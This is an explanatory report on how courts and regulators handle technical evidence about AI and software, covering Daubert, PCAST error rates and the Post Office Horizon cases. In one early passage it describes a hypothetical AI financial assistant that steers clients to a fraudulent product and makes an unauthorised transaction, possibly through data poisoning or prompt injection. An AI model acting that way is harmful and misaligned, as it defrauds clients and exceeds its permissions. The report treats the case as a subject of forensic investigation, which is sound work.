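# Making Technical Evidence About AI Systems Usable and Contestable in Court and Before Regulators

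## What courts and regulators need from evidence about AI

Technical evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is information about how the system works or what it did, which a party presents to someone deciding a dispute. It includes the system's stored records, test results, accounts of which inputs led to an output, and findings from inspecting the model itself. Courts need such evidence when a driverless car crashes or a lender's software refuses a loan, and regulators need it to check whether a product meets a legal duty. The judge, juror or official who decides what happened is called the fact-finder and is rarely an engineer.

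AI enters legal proceedings in two ways. A party may offer an AI system's output to prove something about the world, as when a prosecutor uses a facial-recognition match to place a defendant at the scene of a crime. A draft US rule, Rule 707, covers this kind of output when no expert vouches for it. The system's own behaviour may also be the fact in dispute. For example, if a patient sues a doctor who relied on AI to read a scan, the court has to find out whether the software could detect that disease in that kind of patient. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), part of the fourth edition of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence for US federal judges, discusses both examples. The two uses overlap, because a court cannot judge a facial match without evidence about how the matching software behaves.

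Few people can decide a case from raw logs and tables of test results, so experts reduce them to a score, a sentence or a picture. This step, called abstraction, makes the evidence usable but can hide its uncertainty. As a safeguard, the evidence should be contestable, which means the opposing party has the records, access, time and expertise to find errors in it.

### The questions a fact-finder asks

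Disputes about an AI system's behaviour tend to concern what the system did, why it did it, whether it would do it again and who is responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident that raises all four questions. A financial advice firm deploys an AI assistant from an outside supplier. The assistant draws on a store of documents and on clients' histories, and can carry out transactions that pass certain policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to adapt the model to its job, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden an instruction in text that the assistant read (a prompt injection). The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool.

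Logs, the stored records of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, are the natural evidence of what the assistant did. Here they would cover the instructions in force, the documents the assistant retrieved and each use of the transaction tool. The firm also needs a chain of custody, a documented history showing that nobody has altered the records since they were collected. Some of the best evidence disappears quickly, because the context window, the full text available to the model when it acted, often exists only in working memory.

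Even a complete log could fail to rule out several of the five causes. To find out why the assistant acted, an investigator can replay the incident with one component changed, or use an explanation method, a procedure such as SHAP or LIME for identifying which inputs drove an output. Someone who has the model itself can also compare its weights (the numbers it learned in training) before and after an update, or trace an output back to particular training data. The cause can matter even when the system performs well. Baker and Hobart describe an algorithm that Stanford scientists built to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays, which already outperformed doctors. An outside reviewer then noticed that it gave higher scores to images from portable X-ray machines. Hospitals use these machines for patients in their rooms, who are more often ill, so the type of machine predicted disease without being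 a sign of it. The accuracy figure alone did not reveal this problem, and accuracy might have been lower in a clinic with different equipment.

Tests can help show whether the behaviour would recur. An investigator can repeat a request many times and count the failures, but many models vary their answers between runs, and the supplier may have changed the model since the incident. A fact-finder needs to know how the test was set up as well as the score, because a pass rate is of little use to someone who does not know what counted as a pass. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list test procedures separately from test results in *FALC*, a catalogue of the records that AI systems leave behind, and point out that the procedures can give the results their meaning.

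Responsibility is a legal conclusion, but it also depends on technical records. The catalogue includes version histories, design documents, risk assessments, audit findings and licences, which can show who changed what and who knew of a weakness. In the hypothetical incident, poisoned training data would draw attention to the model's supplier, and a corrupted document store to the firm that ran the model.

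### Three levels of access

How many of these questions anyone can answer depends on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels.

- White-box access means possession of the model's internals and its history: the weights, the training data and the settings used in training. The developer normally has it.
- Grey-box access covers the records of deployment, such as logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls, without the model's internals. A business that runs another company's model is usually in this position.
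- Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. An outside regulator often starts here.

For the financial assistant, the supplier can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The firm can compare its logs with the state of its document store and replay events on the parts it controls. The regulator has to probe the system from outside, perhaps by building a substitute model that imitates it, and can report a cause only with much lower confidence.

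These levels describe only what an investigator has, so a court order can move a litigant from one level to another. Real cases fit the levels less neatly. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt (the standing instructions that the deploying firm gave the model). A supplier with the weights but none of the firm's logs may know how the model could fail but not what it did in the incident under investigation.

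### Admissibility, weight and burden of proof

In a US federal jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear expert evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much it counts (its weight). If the other side objects, the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the legal standard for admission. This burden is separate from the burden of proving the case, which in a criminal trial means proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge can therefore be right to admit evidence even if the jury reasonably finds it too weak to convict on.

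The standard itself has changed a good deal, as the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another chapter of the manual, recounts. From 1923 most courts followed *Frye v. United States*, which asked whether a method had gained general acceptance among scientists in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a dispute over whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. Under Frye a judge could more or less count heads. Under Daubert the judge has to examine the science, and the Court offered five factors as a flexible guide:

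- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now carries the legal test. In the form that took effect on 1 December 2023, it lets a qualified expert testify if the party calling the expert shows that, more likely than not:

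- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Daniel Capra, reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains the amendment in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been treating parts (b) and (d) as matters of weight and leaving them to the jury, so the committee wrote the burden of proof into the text. Part (d) used to require that the expert had applied the method reliably. The committee reworded it to focus the judge on the opinion itself, which must not go further than the method allows. Capra wanted an outright ban on overstatement, but the committee refused, partly because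 members expected disputes over single words such as "definitely". In its official note, the committee tells judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible and warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty for subjective methods.

The Daubert factors were not written with AI in mind, and Baker and Hobart show how each becomes harder to apply. A court must first decide what is being tested: the sensor, the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. Testing also requires a correct answer to compare the output with. Medical diagnosis often has one, since a tumour is either present or absent. Software that predicts reoffending does not, because a prison sentence may change what the person does next. Peer review means little unless the reviewers can see the algorithm, its weights and its data. Operating standards are mostly voluntary, and general acceptance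 of facial recognition as a field does not amount to acceptance of a particular product.

Error rates also depend on the people and conditions in the test. According to Baker and Hobart, the FBI reports an 86% match rate for its facial-recognition system when it compares an image with at least fifty potential matches from state driver's-licence databases. The same software could do worse on another country's population. The phrase "86% accurate" leaves out both the fifty candidates and the population, and a juror could easily mistake the figure for the probability that the defendant is the person in the picture.

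Regulators work under looser rules about what evidence they may consider than federal courts, which must apply Rule 702. A US agency that holds a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act may receive almost any oral or documentary evidence unless it is irrelevant, immaterial or needlessly repetitive, though the agency's order must rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. Flaws that might lead a judge to exclude evidence therefore often affect how much weight the agency gives it instead. Agencies also investigate as well as decide cases, and evidence strong enough to open an inquiry may be too weak to support a penalty. For example, a quick external test of a chatbot can justify a demand for the company's logs even if it could not justify a fine. Regulators must also often decide whether a product is safe to leave on the market, so the risk of recurrence matters more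 than it does in a lawsuit over one past event.

### The lesson of forensic science

The 2023 note's warning about error rates came out of a long failure in the criminal courts. By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 convicted defendants in the United States, many of whom had gone to prison partly because experts told juries that hair, bullets or bite marks tied them to the crime. A 2009 review of these methods by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, found that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently, and with high certainty, connect a trace to a particular person or source. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) summarises the gaps the review identified: few studies of accuracy, no measured error rates, and little protection against examiners'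 bias.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), then set out what would count as adequate proof. It distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had tended to treat as one. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the practitioner used it reliably in the case at hand and claims no more for the result than the studies support. PCAST matched foundational validity to Rule 702(c) and validity as applied to Rule 702(d).

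A method can pass one test and fail the other. Fingerprint comparison, which PCAST judged foundationally valid, can still mislead when the print from the crime scene is more smudged than any print in the studies. PCAST also held that neither long experience nor professional certification can stand in for evidence of accuracy. Where a method depends on human judgement, the only way to measure its accuracy is to give many examiners problems whose answers the researchers already know, and count the mistakes. That is a validation study. (PCAST's term is "black-box study", since it looks at the examiner's answers and ignores the reasoning behind them.)

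The National District Attorneys Association objected that some methods rest on experience and need no validation studies. The US Department of Justice rejected PCAST's view that comparing features is a branch of measurement science. It took up the matter partly because courts had begun to cite PCAST when they limited firearms evidence. In a 2017 addendum, PCAST answered that none of its critics had named a way other than testing to establish that a subjective method works. That answer is convincing on the need for testing, but it does not settle which study designs are good enough, and that debate has continued.

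For AI, foundational validity means that a system performs a task at a known error rate on relevant cases. Validity as applied means that the version used, with its particular settings and input, worked as it did in the tests. Baker and Hobart make much the same distinction. One of their examples is a tool designed to identify offenders who might benefit from alternatives to prison, which a court then uses to help set a sentence. Good test results for the original purpose would not show that the tool is valid for sentencing.

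### One study, three error rates

PCAST's review of firearms evidence shows how much can depend on a small choice in the arithmetic. Examiners compare the marks on a spent cartridge case with marks from test shots and decide whether the same gun fired both. PCAST found only one properly designed study of how often they are right, by the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers gave each of 218 examiners fifteen problems using cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of one model. The examiners did not know that in ten of the fifteen problems, the case came from a different gun than the test shots.

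In 2,178 comparisons, the right answer was "different gun". Examiners gave that answer 1,421 times, wrongly declared a match 22 times, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ (1,421 + 22) | 1.5%, or 1 in 66 |
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0%, or 1 in 99 |
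| Count them as errors | (22 + 735) ÷ 2,178 | 34.8%, or about 1 in 3 |

PCAST recommended leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because the evidence against a defendant will normally be a definite match. In its extreme example, a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 trials. Counting every trial gives an error rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. PCAST also wanted juries to hear the upper end of the 95% confidence range, which is the highest rate the data could reasonably support. For the Ames study, that is 1 in 46 with inconclusive answers left out and 1 in 66 with them counted as correct. But 1 in 66 is also the best estimate with inconclusive answers left out, so a juror who hears only that number cannot tell whether it is a best estimate or an upper limit.

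*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that such studies, unlike PCAST, almost always treat inconclusive answers as correct. Critics object that this rewards examiners for avoiding hard questions. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites the researcher Nicholas Scurich, who argues that inconclusive answers should not be accepted automatically, and notes that the field has no agreed rule for treating them. But counting all 735 inconclusive answers as errors is too harsh, because some cartridge cases carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and some laboratories require very strong evidence to rule a gun out.

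PCAST's figure comes closest to what a jury needs when an examiner has declared a match. It should still come with the number of inconclusive answers, because an innocent defendant is also harmed when an examiner who could have ruled out his gun declines to do so. None of these rates gives the chance that a particular match is false, which also depends on how often examiners recognise true matches and on the other evidence. For this reason, some experts prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each side's account.

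Five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of the 22 false matches. The overall rate therefore overstates the error rate of most examiners and greatly understates that of a few, so a court needs to know how the particular witness performs. A later study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), estimated false-match rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. It helps address PCAST's complaint that one good study was too few. It also found the same clustering, with thirteen examiners responsible for 54 of 112 clear errors. Anyone comparing its rates with the 1.5% from Ames first has to check how each study counted inconclusive answers.

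Study design can change the result even more than counting does. In four earlier studies, the right gun was always among the options, so examiners could succeed by choosing the closest one. The combined false-match rate in those studies was 1 in 5,103. The rate in the Ames study was nearly eighty times higher. A facial recognition test has the same flaw if the right face is always in the database.

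### What contestable means in practice

The Ames figures are contestable because the researchers reported the underlying counts. Anyone with the three numbers can recalculate the rate, dispute the treatment of inconclusive answers and explain to a jury how that treatment changes the rate. The equivalent records for an AI system are the test cases and the method used to choose them, the full results including refusals and failed runs, the system's version and settings, and the logs of the event in dispute. PCAST similarly called for forensic laboratories to open their procedures, results and notes to scientific review.

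US procedure gives parties some right to this material, but how far that right extends is unsettled. In civil cases, an expert's report must disclose the facts or data the expert considered. Baker and Hobart expect repeated fights over whether that includes the data used to train and test an AI system. They also doubt that the 14 days allowed for initial disclosures will always be enough. In criminal cases, the defence can ask to inspect material important to its preparation. Information that weakens a facial recognition match may also fall under the constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the accused.

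Companies often reply that the information is a trade secret. Baker and Hobart doubt that this justifies withholding everything, since judges can restrict who sees the information or examine it in private. They argue that in most settings, a party that wants to rely on an AI output should either disclose the material information behind it, under protection if necessary, or lose the right to use it. They accept that whether a particular dataset or parameter deserves protection is debatable. Idaho has gone further for pretrial risk-assessment tools. Its law opens the records behind them to public inspection and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request.

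Access can also come too late. Suppliers change their models, sometimes without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem for investigators outside the company. A defence expert who gets access six months after the event may be testing a different system. The old version, or at least its records, therefore has to be preserved before anyone knows whether there will be a trial.

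In Daubert, the Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible" testimony. Both require a lawyer who knows what to ask, usually with an expert's help. A defence lawyer who receives only the figure "1 in 99" has no way to discover the 735 inconclusive answers behind it.

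## The Post Office Horizon cases and the problem of expert witnesses

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local branches of the British Post Office. The evidence against them came from Horizon, an accounting system that, as the Law Gazette recounts, was not working properly. The Post Office brought many of these cases itself, because any person or company in England and Wales may start a private prosecution.

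The Horizon cases are relevant to AI because courts relied on a computer's output that the defendants had no real means of testing. Horizon itself contained no AI, and its faults were ordinary programming errors. The engineer who vouched for its output worked for the system's supplier.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, a ruling on a High Court claim by 555 sub-postmasters, Fraser (2019) explained that the accounting was simple in principle. Every four or five weeks, each branch had to balance its books. Horizon started from the cash and stock held at the beginning of the period, added deliveries, recorded each transaction and computed what should be left. The sub-postmaster then counted the actual cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

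A bug could therefore create a shortfall without any money going missing. In 2015, a clerk serving the Scottish town of Dalmellington recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, and each further press of Enter recorded the same delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000, which was £24,000 more than the clerk had received. Fujitsu, the supplier, later found that the same bug had affected dozens of branches since 2010.

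Horizon showed the same kind of shortfall whether the cause was theft, a typing error or a software bug. The Post Office told sub-postmasters to make good the loss, and Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed it. Those who could not pay had to either close the branch or confirm a false balance. Confirming a false balance was false accounting, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to that charge after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. After a guilty plea, no court examined what had caused the shortfall.

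Complaints to the Post Office seldom got further. Pamela Stubbs, one of the claimants, said she had never seen the result of an investigation into her losses. In an earlier judgment, included in the Post Office Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge found that the "investigation" seemed to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", which he did not regard as an investigation in any normal sense.

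### The presumption that a computer works

English law once required the party relying on a computer document to show that the computer could be trusted. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer was operating properly at the time, or that any malfunction was not of a kind that would affect the document's contents.

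In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. The commission thought that certifying increasingly complex systems had become impractical, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering wrong data. The Post Office had also pressed for change, complaining that prosecutions might fail on technical requirements. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption, long used in cases about speed meters and traffic lights, that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

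The presumption is rebuttable. According to the ministry, a defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the party relying on it, who must then prove that it worked. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to justify a search of the supplier's records, and that evidence is in the records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* also objects that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Sub-postmasters had close to black-box access. They could see what they typed and what Horizon displayed, but not the error logs, the program or the changes that Fujitsu's staff had made.

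Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, represented himself when the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He argued that Horizon had caused the loss but could not show how. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

People disagree about how far the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a reporter who has followed the affair closely, says that nobody, to his knowledge, ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. But a rule can influence a trial without being cited, because it shapes what each side expects to have to prove. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had treated Horizon's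 shortfalls as undeniable losses and had proceeded as if defendants had to prove otherwise.

Section 69 might not have protected them either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in *R v Shephard* that a store detective familiar with the shop's tills could satisfy it without being a computer expert. A Fujitsu employee could surely have met that standard for Horizon. The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, using figures from an earlier program called Capture. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner on the scandal, told the House of Lords that Capture was also faulty and relied on corrupted floppy disks (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government has agreed to compensate those affected, but in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

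### What the error records contained

The civil claim gave sub-postmasters access to Fujitsu's fault records, which defendants in the criminal courts had lacked. When a branch reported a problem that the helpdesk could not solve, Fujitsu's engineers opened a ticket, called a PEAK, and recorded their investigation in it. If the fault might recur, they also wrote an entry in the Known Error Log, describing the symptoms and how support staff should respond. There were more than 200,000 tickets and several thousand log entries. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log and disputed its relevance. After the trial, it emerged that Fujitsu still had thousands of earlier versions of log entries that it had said were gone.

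Jason Coyne was the computing expert for the sub-postmasters, and Robert Worden was the computing expert for the Post Office. They agreed that Horizon had contained bugs that affected branch accounts. In a joint statement, they counted between 12 and 29 bugs with strong evidence of a lasting effect. They disagreed about what this implied.

Coyne started with tickets and log entries. He looked for faults that had changed a branch's accounts, and traced how long each had lasted and how Fujitsu had responded. Worden started with the system's design and the safeguards meant to catch errors. He then estimated the number of bugs, how many branches each had affected and how much money was involved, and compared the total with the losses the sub-postmasters claimed. By his estimate, bugs could account for only a tiny fraction of those losses.

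Worden sensibly tried to estimate how often bugs caused harm, which a list of bugs does not show. But his calculation depended on assumptions about undetected bugs and on averages across a very large number of accounts. The judge rejected the calculation and preferred Coyne's evidence.

Such averages can mislead. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce twelve accounts a year for fifteen years, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Then 99.99% of the accounts are free of this error, but because there are 2.16 million of them, the bug still creates 216 false shortfalls. Prosecutors choose accounts with large shortfalls that nobody can explain, and false shortfalls will be far more common in that group than among accounts overall. A jury needs to know how often a shortfall of that kind comes from a bug rather than from theft, which the overall error rate does not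 measure.

The trial also settled a dispute about remote access. For years the Post Office had assured sub-postmasters, journalists and politicians that nobody outside a branch could alter that branch's accounts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so, sometimes without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. A senior Fujitsu employee disputed this in a written statement and later had to correct himself. The judge found that Fujitsu could insert, change and delete branch data. In the version of Horizon used before 2010, Fujitsu staff could add transactions that appeared to come from the branch.

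Remote access was a serious gap in the chain of custody. The prosecution assumed that the records showed what people in the branch had done, but someone else could have written part of them remotely. Fujitsu's logs could not always show whether this had happened, because for several years they recorded when the most privileged users logged on and off, but not what they did while logged on.

One of the agreed questions for the trial was how far Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. The Post Office had used the word "robust" for years in letters, press statements and prosecutions. The judge found the original system not remotely robust, the version introduced in 2010 better but still questionable, and the version in use from 2017 much improved. The Post Office had used the same word for all three, and nobody who heard it in court could tell which version it described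 or which faults the Post Office knew about.

### The supplier's engineer as expert witness

In several prosecutions, the Post Office relied on statements from Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had helped to design Horizon. He testified at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, and was charged with stealing about £74,000. The defence's expert, Charles McLachlan, could describe ways Horizon might have failed, but he did not have the records to show whether any of them had happened at her branch. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

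Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had written a note about a newly discovered bug that made losses disappear from some branches' screens but not from the Post Office's accounts. The defence did not receive it. Misra's branch had used the older version of Horizon, so this bug could not have caused her shortfall. The note was still relevant because jurors who were told that Horizon was reliable could have asked how many other bugs had gone unnoticed and how Fujitsu had found this one.

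In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence. Clarke thought Jenkins had broken his duty to the court and that the Post Office should never use him as an expert again. The convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until years later. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's witnesses repeated information from Jenkins, but the Post Office did not call him, so the sub-postmasters' lawyers could not question him about it. The judge was concerned enough about the evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases to refer the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

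The Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an abuse of the court's process. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. That year Jenkins told the public inquiry that he had not understood an expert's duties, and denied trying to mislead anyone. Duncan Atkinson, a barrister who reviewed the prosecutions for the inquiry, found that the Post Office had failed to instruct Jenkins properly as an expert witness.

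Jenkins was called because he knew a great deal about Horizon. An engineer in his position can usefully explain what a log entry means or how two components exchange data. He is less suited to give an opinion on whether the whole system is reliable, because his employer has a commercial interest in the answer and he may be judging his own work. A court hearing evidence from an AI developer's employee would face the same problem. It could let the employee explain technical details and ask an independent expert whether the system is reliable.

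### Do experts favour the side that hires them?

An expert who doesn't work for a supplier can still lean towards one side. Lawyers look for experts whose views suit them, so prosecution and defence experts might differ only because of how the lawyers chose them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of that selection from any effect of being hired (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

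Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from case files. They assigned the experts at random to two groups, and led one group to believe they were working for the prosecution and the other for the defence. Each expert briefly met a lawyer from the supposed side. They all then received the same four files and scored each offender with two standard risk assessment tools.

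The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Because they were assigned to sides at random, selection cannot explain the gap. It was wider on the Psychopathy Checklist, which asks the assessor to judge traits such as lack of remorse, than on the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions. On the Psychopathy Checklist, the gap reached about 0.85 standard deviations for one file. The effect varied between files, and not every expert showed it.

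These were mental health professionals, so the effect may differ in size for software engineers. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, since real experts spend far longer with the lawyers and may hope for more work from them. The difference between the two tools also suggests that fixing the test cases and scoring rules before seeing any results would be a partial remedy, because it leaves less room for bias. The expert would still make choices in setting up the test, and Worden's calculation depended largely on choices of that kind.

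A partisan expert is harder to correct when experts are scarce and expensive, because the other side may have none. Very few people outside Fujitsu understood Horizon, and hardly any sub-postmaster could have paid one of them to spend months reading error records. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters also lacked the computing knowledge and forensic accounting skills to find the faults themselves. The 555 claimants were able to challenge Horizon only by suing together with outside funding. They settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. According to Lord Beamish, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

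### Joint statements, joint questioning and court-appointed experts

English civil courts can order the two sides' experts to meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, with reasons. This saves time and can expose weak points. In the Horizon trial, the joint statement meant the Post Office could no longer treat the existence of bugs as an open question. But experts can also reach agreement by using wording that each of them reads differently. The Horizon experts agreed on "between 12 and 29 bugs", but that range hides a disagreement about which incidents count as separate bugs and what amounts to strong evidence. A joint statement is also of little use if neither expert has seen the important records.

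Another method is concurrent evidence, which Australian courts developed and English lawyers call hot-tubbing. Both experts give evidence together, and the judge takes them through the disputed points one by one. Each can respond directly to the other, and a judge who does not understand an answer can immediately ask the second expert whether it is right. But a fluent or senior expert can dominate a more careful one, and the judge has to know the material well enough to notice. The method suits a judge sitting alone better than a jury trial, where lawyers expect to control the questioning and jurors may be swayed by the more confident speaker.

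The experts in the Horizon trial gave evidence separately, but a delay gave them time to reconsider their opinions after hearing the other witnesses, which experts normally get very little of. The Post Office had applied unsuccessfully to have Fraser removed as judge, and this left almost eleven weeks between most of the factual evidence and the experts' own. Fraser thought it notable how each expert used that time. A planned pause of a week or two would give experts some of the same benefit in other technical cases.

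US federal judges can also appoint an expert themselves under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, either at a party's request or on their own initiative. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side may depose the expert before trial and cross-examine them in court. The parties can still call their own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the appointed expert in shares the judge sets, while public funds cover the cost in criminal cases.

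Court appointment removes the link between an expert's pay and one side's success, but judges rarely use it. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about four in five of the judges who replied had never appointed an expert. Many thought appointment was for exceptional cases, and some had trouble finding a suitable person. This could be particularly hard for AI, where many of the people who understand a leading system have worked for its developer or a competitor. Judges may also defer too much to the experts they appoint. Those who had appointed experts reported that the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice, so a neutral expert's mistake may be harder to correct than a partisan one's.

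Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the sub-postmasters at the trial, draw a more practical lesson from it in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*. They argue that a party should put forward a realistic case and support it with careful evidence from experts and factual witnesses. Expert and factual evidence depend on each other. Coyne's reading of the tickets carried more weight because Roll could describe what engineers had done.

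Criminal courts in England and Wales have tightened the duties of individual experts. The Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* describes new disclosure requirements for expert reports from 18 November 2025. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee also supported requiring experts to state which regulator, if any, oversees them, but postponed a final decision. Its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that procedural rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, which judges still decide under the common law.

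### Reforming the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable, how hard it was to rebut and what might replace it. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records.

| Software-generated, so within the reform | Merely recorded, so outside it |
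|---|---|
| Figures from accounting systems such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Results from fraud or plagiarism detection software | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on entries in devices, such as handheld devices in hospitals | Breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from mobile phones |

Some such distinction is necessary, because a rule covering every email would burden almost every prosecution. But the last row is hard to defend on technical grounds. A breathalyser takes a physical measurement, and its software converts that into an alcohol level. A phone extraction report depends on software that decodes databases, recovers deleted items and assigns times to them. Either program can have a bug. The better reason for leaving breathalysers out is the very large number of driving cases that courts handle, which is an argument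 about workload rather than reliability.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption were both out of date. It was concerned about software that produces probabilistic results, such as biometric matching. Asking whether a computer was "operating properly" does little to test such software, because the software can run exactly as designed and still give a wrong answer. The project also warned that reform would need money as well as new rules. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, referred the ministry to detailed submissions by the digital evidence specialist Peter Sommer and the computing experts Alistair Kelman and James Christie. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, argues that the presumption speeds up cases because courts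 can skip a technical examination, and that it rests on a naive belief that impressive machines must be reliable.

In 2021, Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Mason and Thimbleby, proposed a compromise. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose a modest set of documents, such as the known-error log, the security standards in use and any audit reports. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these documents were missing or gave cause for concern. In the Horizon cases, the first step would have produced the Known Error Log. Someone would still have had to read several thousand entries, but a defence expert could have started by looking for the symptoms that the branch had reported.

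In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and other members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back the substance of section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity, supported requirements for admitting computer evidence. The government objected, as it had to earlier proposals, that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could cause long delays. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron replied that the law could not reasonably leave such widespread evidence beyond challenge.

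A revised amendment in March partly met the objection. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. For any other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, another veteran of the sub-postmasters' campaign, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He said that criminal justice continued to function in both countries.

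Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, a problem the amendment left largely to later rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Arbuthnot accepted that this might be the right course, but said it left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

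On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The draft was narrower than the amendment and aimed to improve compliance with existing law on business records and on computer statements that depend on information supplied by people. That law expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

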